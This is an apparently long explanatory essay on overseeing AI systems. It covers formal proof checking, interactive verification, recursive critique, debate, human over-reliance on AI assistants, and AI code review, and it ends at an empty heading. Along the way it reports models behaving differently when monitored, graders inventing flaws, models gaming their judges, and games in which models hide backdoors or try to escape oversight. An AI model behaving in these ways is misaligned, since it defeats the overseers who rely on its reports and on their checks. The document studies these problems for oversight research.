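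Experiments are less reliable when they test the AI system itself. A steel panel behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching, but AISI found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are monitored. A model that behaves well in a simulation may therefore not do so in use.

### How a proof checker works

Outcomes and experiments cover only the cases that occur. A formal proof can cover infinitely many, and a proof checker confirms it one small step at a time. Someone first has to write the claim in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In formal terms, if a = 2m and b = 2n for some whole numbers m and n, there must be a whole number k for which a + b = 2k. The proof is short:

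1. a + b = 2m + 2n, by putting 2m in place of a and 2n in place of b.
2. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law.
3. Therefore k = m + n is a number of the kind required.

At each step, the checker compares the symbols with the pattern of the rule that the step cites. If step 2 had ended in 2mn, the symbols would not match the pattern and the checker would reject the proof. This comparison is mechanical and requires no insight into numbers.

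Nobody writes a long proof at this level of detail. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a mathematician or an AI system gives larger instructions, and helper programs search for the elementary steps. Those programs may contain bugs and the AI system may be guessing, but neither can make a false proof pass, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every elementary step at the end. People have to trust the kernel and the basic axioms, but not the source of the proof. Specialists can study the kernel's code and write independent versions to run on the same proof. A proof with ten million steps takes longer to check than one with ten, but it requires no extra trust.

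The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes how certifying results changes mathematics. Mathematicians cannot personally verify every result they need, so they have tended to rely on people they know and journals they trust. With Lean, which checks proofs by computer, they can build on a result wherever it came from, even if its proof was written by AI and none of them has read it.

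### Proofs about software

Formal proof also suits software, because a program's code has an exact meaning. But someone has to state what the program should do. For a function that sorts a company's orders by date, a natural requirement is that no order in the output comes before one with an earlier date. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this requirement, so the statement also has to require that the output contains exactly the orders that went in. Even then, if the statement compares only the dates as written, a proof would not reveal that orders from different time zones can be sorted wrongly.

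This method has long been rare because proofs take so much work to write. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify. The proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires.

A proof can also cover a much narrower property, such as that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The program could still calculate the wrong answer. But attackers often break into computers by exploiting memory errors, so ruling them out is valuable, and far more projects could obtain such proofs if an AI system wrote them.

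### Checking an answer without seeing inside the model

Some claims have no complete formal proof but have a structure that tests can use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a series of checks that lets a user accept such a claim without seeing the model's internals or an account of how it found the answer. She rejects the claim if any check fails or she runs out of time. The number of checks she needs depends on how likely each one is to expose a false claim.

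Matrix multiplication shows that checking a result can take far less work than producing it. Suppose an AI system multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returns C as their product. Repeating the work by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check instead uses a random list, r, of 1,000 zeros and ones. The user's computer multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r, which takes about three million multiplications in total. If C is wrong anywhere, the two answers differ at least half the time. Repeating the check with new random lists soon makes a missed error very unlikely.

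In other tasks, errors can be too rare for random checks to find reliably. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule meets all 200 of its requirements, such as never putting one speaker in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a single random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it, and checking 100 different requirements finds it only half the time, so a user who needs certainty has to check all 200.

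People also make mistakes while checking. If the model always answers adequately and the user carries out each check correctly 98 per cent of the time, a true claim has at least about an 82 per cent chance of passing ten checks, and at least about a 67 per cent chance of passing twenty. Adding checks protects against false claims but leads users to reject more true ones.

The theory specifies how reliable each check must be, but nobody has yet measured how reliable people are in this procedure. In simulations on two sets of very hard exam questions, a second language model took the user's place. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

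### Questions with no formal statement, and rivals with no restriction

These guarantees apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. The most serious objection to relying on certification is that many important questions have no formal statement. A proof checker can confirm that a tram timetable has no collisions, but not that the city should build the tram. There is also no agreed formula for whether an AI model is safe to release. Someone has to decide which testable claims would answer such a question, and no test can show that the decision is right. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University points out in the Simons Foundation's article that even in mathematics, Lean can certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35 but not whether the result is interesting.

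Certifying a result also does not show what the agent did to obtain it. An agent could break into another company's computers and use them to find a proof, and the checker would rightly accept it. An overseer would also need to monitor the agent's conduct, and reading its reasoning, when people can follow it, is one of the better ways to do that.

Supporters of certification have an equally serious objection to restriction: competition may defeat it. If unreadable reasoning is cheaper to run or more capable, a company that refuses to use it will lose customers to one that does, and the unreadable systems will spread anyway. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying its design and taking it further. Pachocki has warned of a race into systems that cannot be monitored. A restriction that binds every leading developer would remove much of this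 pressure, but governments would have to agree on it and be able to detect violations.

They would also have to decide what to prohibit. Recurrent depth comes in degrees, so a ban needs a limit, and engineers may find designs that the wording doesn't cover. The online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* includes a proposal to regulate the ability to monitor instead of the architecture. A developer could proceed only while it could show that its monitoring worked, whether by reading chains of thought or by examining the model's internal computations. If a new design or training method broke the monitoring, the developer could undo the change and continue. The rule would still depend on a trustworthy test of monitoring, and a model that behaves differently when observed could make the monitoring look better than it is.

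## Does checking stay easier than doing as layers are added?

Recursive critique, recursive reward modelling and debate all depend on judging work being easier than doing it, even when the work is itself a judgement. If this holds at every level, people can keep control by moving up a level whenever the current one becomes too hard. If it stops holding after one or two levels, adding more takes time without improving oversight.

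Early experiments, such as Ought's relay of programmers, tested whether small pieces of work can add up to a large one. In 2021 OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising passages, then those summaries, and so on, so that a person could judge one step without reading the book. The book summaries were usually sensible but seldom as good as a person's. Neither project tested whether an extra layer of checking works better than spending the same effort in a simpler way.

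### People checking people

Wen and colleagues, who proposed recursive self-critiquing, did make that comparison. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them experienced at labelling data, and gave them multiple-choice exam questions, 64 in each subject. Some participants answered a question alone. Others were critics at one of three layers. They read two of those answers and two critiques from each layer below their own, then answered the question themselves. The researchers assigned people to layers at random and allowed 20 minutes per question.

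On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 per cent for people answering alone to 83, 91 and 94 per cent over the three layers. But someone at the third layer draws on the work of six other people, and taking the most common answer from seven people working alone already gives 86 per cent accuracy. The table compares different ways of using seven judgements.

| How the seven judgements are used | Mathematics (% correct) | English reading (% correct) |
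|---|---|---|
| Seven separate answers, then a vote | 85.9 | 57.0 |
| Two answers and five critiques, then a vote among the critics | 88.3 | 63.3 |
| Two answers, two critiques and three second-layer critiques, then a vote among the last three | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| Two answers, two critiques, two second-layer critiques and one third-layer critique | 93.8 | 67.2 |

At equal effort, the layers therefore add about 8 points in mathematics and 10 in English, compared with 27 and 18 in the raw scores. With 64 questions, 8 points is a difference of five questions. In three other subjects, the experiment stopped at the second layer, which beat a vote among five separate answers by 2 to 5 points. In one of them, Chinese reading, a vote among first-layer critics did exactly as well as the second layer. Most of the results favour the added layers, so the advantage is probably real, but it is modest.

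It is less clear whether the work became easier. People took about 15 minutes per mathematics question at every layer, though in Chinese reading the time fell from 18 minutes to 10. They also became more confident. But participants at the upper layers still answered the original question, with more material available. The experiment therefore measures how much that material helps people who could attempt the question anyway, while recursive critique is meant for overseers who could not.

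### When the work comes from a model

The same participants then judged the output of two Qwen2.5 models, one with about ten times as many parameters as the other. The questions were harder, and the models answered them better than the participants did. The models wrote the answers and the lower layers of critique, and a person supplied only the last layer.

| Task and model | Person alone (% correct) | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
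|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, smaller model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, larger model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Much of the first gain in accuracy comes from seeing answers from a model with more knowledge. But people who saw two AI answers were also 2 to 7 points more accurate than those answers, so they contributed something themselves. The third layer lowered accuracy in three settings and raised it in one, for a net loss of one question in 256. Wen and colleagues did not compare these results with voting at equal effort. They also removed every question that the model always got wrong, the kind on which an overseer most needs help.

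Models checking their own work gained little. On competition mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy rose from 31.7 per cent to 34.6, 35.2 and 35.9 over three layers of checking. The model gave the right answer 98 per cent of the time when both answers it was shown were right, and about 1 per cent of the time when both were wrong. When only one was right, it chose correctly in 55 per cent of cases at the first layer and 52 per cent at the third, hardly better than tossing a coin. The extra layers passed on whatever answers the lower ones agreed on and rarely found a mistake.

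One explanation is that a model reviewing its own answers tends to have the same gaps each time, whereas every layer in the first experiment brought in another person, who might know what the others had missed. A person overseeing layers of AI critiques may also focus on the points the model noticed. Another explanation is that nobody had trained these models specifically to check critiques, and later work suggests that such training helps.

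Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, but it could earn full reward by predicting the experts' grade and inventing flaws to justify it. They therefore trained a second model to check whether each alleged flaw was real and justified the grade. When they added this check to the grader's training, the average quality of its reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and its grades were no less accurate. The second model produced those quality scores itself, which weakens them as evidence. But experts' spot checks agreed well with the labels from the combined system, and the last two rounds of training used no human labels. Shao and colleagues report that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one and takes models fewer examples to learn.

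*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the work similarly. One step searches pieces of a solution for errors, and a separate step takes 16 votes on whether each alleged error is real. Adding these steps to two existing checking methods made them reject more wrong solutions than simple voting did, with the same limit on rejecting correct ones.

Neither system helps with an error that every search misses. The automatic labelling in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for example, counts a proof as correct when repeated searches find no valid flaw.

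A critique can also make checking feel easier by narrowing what people look at. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference paper by supervising a shared AI critique, and all four found this easier than a full review. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The trial covered only one paper, so it cannot show why the scores were closer together. If the shared critique was the reason, the four ratings provide less information than four independent ones would.

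### What a judge gains from a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who knew little about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. Another group questioned a single adviser, which argued for the statement it was assigned, whether true or false. The study collected 507 human judgements across five experiments.

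Accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after a debate and fell from 51 to 49 per cent after a conversation with the single adviser. The groups started ten points apart, which weakens the comparison. By design, about half the participants held a false general belief about the technology, and the debate group began below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. At the end, 53 of 92 people in the debate group were right, compared with 39 of 80 in the adviser group, a difference that chance could easily produce. The change within the debate group is harder to attribute to chance, because clearly more people moved from the wrong statement to the right one than the other way.

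Carro and colleagues also tried adding a layer after the debate. Having people discuss what they had read in small groups did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62 per cent. Combining their separate judgements in a vote weighted by confidence worked better, and group accuracy rose from 46 per cent before the debate to 65 per cent after it. Separate opinions were also valuable in the experiments on critique.

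AI judges gave mixed results. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. These judges mostly knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so their scores had less room to rise and more room to fall. The study's title therefore compares groups that started with unequal knowledge.

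*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, offers a reason why some AI judges benefit from debate and others don't. A weaker model had to label a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles as right or wrong. It read either the answer and a defence of it, or a debate that included a critic. The critic improved the labels in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

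In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage did not determine whether the judge benefited from a critic. The judge seemed to benefit only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that adding a layer can lead the layer above to check less.

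In the debate, a single critique produced the whole improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

### Training against a judge

A protocol that barely changes the labels could still matter in training, where a model's many thousands of attempts can expose its judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics without using the correct answers. A weaker Gemini model was the judge. In the simpler version, the judge voted eight times on each solution, and the model's reward, r, was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and was rewarded with 1 − r.

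| What supplied the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth, a small gain of two percentage points. The critic's effect on later training matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell as the model learned to win votes for wrong answers. In fields with no answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer than one whose accuracy peaks and then declines.

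With the ordinary judge, letting the model reply to the critic brought no advantage. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, a critique improved accuracy, and adding a reply raised it further, almost to the level the ordinary judge had reached with one critique. Among the experiments here, this is the clearest sign that more layers can compensate for a weaker overseer. However, supporters of debate need that to hold much more generally, and weakening the judge is not quite the same as making the debater far more capable.

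Kenton and colleagues also had to limit the length of critiques because the critic otherwise learned to win by writing more. In a separate test, they rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The model could learn to recognise that verdict, so a critic can identify the right answer and still struggle to convince the judge of it.

Kenton and colleagues describe two other debate studies from 2026. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the best of several attempts. They found that a critic improved accuracy, but that optimising the critic added little. Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics. The solutions improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge.

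### Letting the advisers settle it

If weak judges can't decide between two strong arguments, it may be better to ask the advisers to resolve the dispute themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 expert-level questions on which two AI advisers disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each adviser had to defend its first answer. In the other condition, the advisers looked for the exact point where they differed, and either could adopt the other's answer. After up to five turns in both conditions, a much weaker model gave the verdict.

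The judge was right 49.2 per cent of the time after debates, 57.0 per cent after reading separate advice from both models, and 62.1 per cent after disagreement resolution. One of the two answers was always correct, so choosing at random would score 50 per cent, and the debates therefore gave the judge no useful guidance. Disagreement resolution beat debate in ten of twelve combinations of judge, advisers and question set, but its advantage depended heavily on the advisers. It averaged 21 percentage points for one pair and 4 for the other, and for the second pair separate advice did better than either method.

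These results reflect the advisers more than the judge. The better adviser was right 64.6 per cent of the time before any discussion, so trusting it would have been slightly more accurate than the whole procedure, if anyone had known which adviser to trust. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge tested for this then accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so it almost never rejected a wrong answer they had agreed on.

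Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, and they note that both their method and debate are vulnerable if that assumption is wrong. Cooperation seems like a sensible way to get better answers from honest advisers with different strengths. It is a weak check on advisers that might share a mistake or an aim, because it removes the opponent whose job is to object. Stronger judges also did slightly better with debates, which suggests that they could make use of the conflict.

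### A wider gap

Most of these experiments use one or two gaps in ability between the overseer and the system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, varied the gap systematically by having many pairs of models play four games. In one, the overseer judged a debate. In the others, it tried to unmask a liar in the party game Mafia, find a backdoor hidden in a program, or stop a simulated AI system from escaping. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, as in chess, one for its play as overseer and one for its play as the overseen system. If the overseer's rating is G and the other side's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

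p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give one half. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then considered oversight in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Smaller steps make each stage easier but add more stages that could fail.

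Suppose the task favours the overseer, so that it has a 200-point lead over an opponent of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a player's rating. The final system is 500 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 300 points behind and has a 15 per cent chance. With two steps of 250, it is 50 points behind at each and wins 43 per cent of the time, which makes 18 per cent for both. With three steps it is 33 points ahead at each and wins 55 per cent of the time, but the chance of winning all three is only 16 per cent. The same formula gives these results for other gaps:

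| Gap in general ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 points | 43% | 37% | 29% | 22% |
| 500 points | 15% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 1,000 points | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Extra stages help when the gap is wide, but they restore very little of the chance of success lost to the gap. Using ratings from the actual games, Engels and colleagues estimated the best achievable chance of success at a 400-point gap as 9.4 per cent for the simulated escape, 10.0 per cent for backdoors, 13.5 per cent for Mafia and 51.7 per cent for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half the time.

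The calculation understates the chance that oversight succeeds in one respect, because it counts a single lost stage as total failure, whereas real overseers could repeat a check or combine several. It may overstate that chance in another, because it treats stages as independent when one undetected fault could weaken every later stage. The models were also only playing the part of deceivers. The change in ratings with ability may be the more useful result. On one set of debate questions, stronger judges did better while stronger debaters gained no advantage, which is a good sign for oversight. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers gained more than stronger overseers, mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

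Other work supports the general pattern but doesn't settle its cause. *Variation in Verification* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the checker and found that errors from the strongest models were harder to detect. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models against various judges and found that better judges were fooled less thoroughly. However, twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its distance from the model it judged.

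### What would settle the question

None of these studies varies both the number of layers and the capability gap while holding effort equal. An experiment that did so would give every group the same questions, with answers that experts have established and participants cannot look up. Members of one group would answer separately and vote. Other groups would spend the same total time on one, two, three or four layers of critique or debate. Total time needs to be equal because a third-layer critic who reads six earlier documents may work much longer than someone who answers alone. The experiment would then repeat these comparisons with stronger AI systems and with overseers who have less expertise.

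The questions should include some on which every lower layer makes the same mistake, because Wen and colleagues' models almost never recovered from such mistakes and their experiment with human overseers left out many of these cases. The organisers would also need far more than 64 questions. If each group worked on a separate set, each set would need about 700 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 85 to 90 per cent. Giving every group the same questions would reduce that number.

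If deeper layers kept or increased their lead over voting as the gap widened, that would be strong evidence that people can oversee more capable systems by moving up a level. If layers beyond the first critique added nothing, like the further rounds of rebuttal in the May 2026 study, overseers would do better to spend their time on one good critic and several independent judges.

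## Do AI assistants help people catch the errors of AI systems?

A good critic helps an overseer only if it makes her better at finding mistakes, and you may not be able to tell from her average score whether it does. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Working alone, a person correctly answers 70 of those 90 and 5 of the 10 the AI gets wrong. When she can see the AI's answers, she gets 86 of the 90 right but only 2 of the 10. Her score rises from 75 to 88, but she corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes than before, and she would have scored 90 by accepting every answer without reading it.

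Researchers call this over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong AI suggestion that one would otherwise have rejected. They hope for complementarity, in which a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the potential for this by Ω, the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. In the example, Ω falls from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. A perfect method of choosing between the person's answer and the AI's could therefore score 95 per cent before the person saw the AI's answers, but only 92 per cent afterwards. An assistant strengthens oversight only if people do better on the questions the AI gets wrong.

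### Choosing between the AI's best answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. The questions covered factual knowledge, reasoning, long texts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. Over 420 people answered them without the study's assistants, though they could search the internet and use other AI tools. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the study took its most common response as its answer.

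On the 952 questions in the main test, the model scored 68.9 per cent and a majority vote of the people scored 49.9 per cent. The researchers then combined the two by using the human answer when the model was unsure of its own. The best combination scored 69.3 per cent, a gain of about four questions over the model alone. The study had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, so the gain may be luck.

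Ω was 8.9 per cent, so choosing perfectly between the two answers would have scored nearly 78 per cent. The combination missed almost all of that gain because the model's confidence poorly predicted its errors. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues then tried two kinds of help on 122 questions that the model was least confident about. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model split the question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to a person and combined the results.

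| Questions | People alone (% correct) | With the AI's two best answers | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46) | 43.5 | 60.9 | 35.8 |
| AI wrong (76) | 19.3 | 24.6 | 20.5 |
| All 122 | 28.4 | 38.3 | 26.3 |

With two answers to choose from, people did slightly better than the model alone, which scored 37.7 per cent. But about two-thirds of their improvement over working alone came from the 46 questions the model answered correctly. On the 76 it got wrong, they improved by 5 points, which could easily be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. People still adopted one of the model's suggestions in 61 per cent of those cases. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but the evidence does not fully support that, because people did no worse on these questions than they had alone. The results also do not show that the assistant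 helped people catch errors.

The results for subtasks varied widely and come from very few questions. People got 4 more of 16 questions about long stories right, 2 more of 20 that required a web search, and 2 more of 11 from a very hard academic exam, but 5 fewer of 12 on graduate-level science. When the task was to detect deception, the combined answers were wrong for all 17 transcripts, while people working alone had been right about half the time. The model had split up the topic of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the subtasks was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Critics of decomposition had warned of this kind of failure.

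### A larger test with a worse result

Shi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the first study, ran a follow-up using 3,957 questions chosen for their relevance to safety, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. To discourage people from simply accepting the AI's top answer, they showed three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence.

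People had more room to contribute this time. Groups of three people, voting without help, scored 62.5 per cent, close to the 65.3 per cent scored by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, and Ω was 12.7 per cent. But when people saw the three candidates, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent, so they corrected about 280 of its mistakes instead of about 500. A version with subtasks and a Gemini model produced a similar fall, from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions the models got right.

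Some of the lost corrections were serious. In one set, people recognised 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with three candidate answers, and 84.9 per cent with subtasks. Listing alternatives did little to prevent these losses. On the set about lying models, when the AI's first choice was wrong but the correct answer was on the list, people who picked from the list chose the correct answer only 11 per cent of the time.

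The design has two weaknesses. Shi and colleagues have no record of assigning people to the conditions at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. On two of the eight sets, the assistant could not search the web but the comparison model could, so people sometimes saw worse advice than the comparison assumes. Still, it is hard to attribute all of the fall of about 15 points with both methods to these weaknesses. The fall is the clearest sign so far that an assistant can make people less useful as overseers without lowering their average score.

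### Evidence without a verdict

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the kind of help matters a great deal. People judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The study's fact-checking model searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of people.

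However, people were more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 per cent or lower, scoring 71.3 per cent against its 60.5 per cent. Using the human vote for those sentences and the model's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Jain and colleagues then showed separate groups different parts of the model's output and compared their judgements on the same 280 sentences with those of people who had no help.

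| What people saw | Where the AI's verdict was right | Where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
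| Two opposing cases, as in a one-round debate | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest output helped most when the model was right but did harm when it was wrong, so it made little difference to average accuracy. Only quotations without a conclusion clearly raised average accuracy. A quotation can be useful even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and people who see no verdict have to reach their own. When the AI was wrong, accuracy with quotations rose only slightly, from 61.5 to 64.0 per cent, which could be chance, so showing evidence avoided the harm but did not demonstrably make people better at catching the AI's errors.

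When people who were shown quotations judged the low-confidence sentences, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent. Practice may explain part of this result, because Jain and colleagues let people from the earlier rounds take part. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3 per cent with practised people working without help. By then, quotations made no measurable difference, and showing the model's full output with its confidence made people less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore stop helping the same people, or make them less accurate, once they are good at the task.

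The combined system also leaves many of the model's errors unreviewed. The model made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences where it had low confidence. Nobody reviewed the other 125 or so, because the model had high confidence in its answers. An overseer who checks only an AI system's low-confidence answers will miss its high-confidence errors, however good her assistant is.

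### Default judgments in Los Angeles

A court enters a default judgment when a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgment from debt collectors each year, and the court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) examined 188 cases in which the court had granted the request and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

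They built an assistant that checks each case against seven legal requirements, such as whether the collector has proved the date of the last payment. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why and links to the relevant quotation in the filings. Its software confirms that each quotation appears there. In the trial, 66 law students trained for 80 minutes and then reviewed cases, spending up to ten minutes on each. Random assignment determined whether they had the assistant.

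With the assistant, students' average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88 to 94 per cent, and they took 26 per cent less time. The assistant alone scored about 93 per cent, so the students may have improved on its answers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students with the assistant caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the collector had asked for more than its complaint allowed, compared with 11 for those without it, an improvement that would matter a lot to defendants.

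When the assistant was wrong, students who saw its recommendations rejected most of them, but students without it tended to get slightly more of those cases right. The assistant still improved overall accuracy because its advice was usually good and its wrong advice prevented few corrections. That trade-off is worthwhile for a court that gives each case four minutes, because the practical alternative is a hurried reviewer working alone. The result is less reassuring for overseeing a powerful AI system, where people most need to find the mistakes that the assistant misses.

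The trial also differs from the earlier studies because the students were checking a debt collector's paperwork for faults, not an AI system's work. The assistant was therefore less likely to share the author's mistakes than a model checking a similar model's work would be.

### Code review

AI assistants for overseers have been used longest and most widely in software. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) built on a 2022 project in which OpenAI researchers trained models to critique answers. Their own critic, CriticGPT, pointed out faults in code that ChatGPT had written. To test it, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into that code and record where they were. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than other experienced contractors did, although those contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example.

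People who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They seldom added problems it had missed, and contributed mainly by removing some of the bugs it had invented.

CriticGPT also found mistakes that people had overlooked in ordinary work. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed in 24 per cent of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a substantially lower rating in 6 per cent of cases. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques improved reviewers' judgement, because CriticGPT had selected the answers in the first group. But CriticGPT did direct people to real faults they would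 probably have missed.

An AI critic that flags every possible error wastes its users' time. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that had to explain their verdict and propose a fix accepted only 0.8 per cent of buggy test programs but rejected 16 per cent of correct ones. If 10 of every 100 programs had a bug, such a reviewer would catch nearly all 10 but wrongly reject about 14 correct ones, so more than half of its rejections would be false alarms.

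OpenAI chose to tolerate more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms when it built a reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), the value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to repair later, checking a reviewer's comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with an 80 per cent chance of being right saves an average of 41 minutes (48 − 5 − 2). One with a 10 per cent chance loses an average of 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9). Trębacz and colleagues add that people will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, even if it could find many bugs. They also let the reviewer search the whole project and run code, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

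By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside OpenAI. Inside the company, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of its comments. It commented on 36 per cent of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46 per cent of those comments led to an edit, compared with 53 per cent of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer works about as well on AI-written code as on human code, but the same underlying model writes and reviews the AI-written code and may overlook the same faults in both roles. As computing time decreased, the reviewer's ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human code.

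These figures are good evidence that programmers find the comments useful, but they don't measure whether people catch what the reviewer misses, because a bug it overlooks produces no comment to count. This gap matters more because the reviewer is designed to limit false alarms. It leaves out many uncertain findings, and a programmer may take the lack of a comment as approval. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk. They report that accepted changes have needed fewer later bug fixes, but give no figure.

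The controlled evidence is more discouraging, though some of it is old. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from a review by ChatGPT. When they did, they kept 89 per cent of the issues it raised and found a greater number of minor problems than they did unaided, but not a greater number of serious ones. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes in which developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant. Changes also took longer on average to close.

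Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not help people judge it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for checking the work of an agent that searches the web, which lists what the task required and what the agent assumed. The 12 people who tried it found errors faster than with the existing display, but their verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few for a firm conclusion, but users could easily rate a tool highly because it speeds up checking, even if it also makes them more confident in their mistakes.

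### Why the results differ

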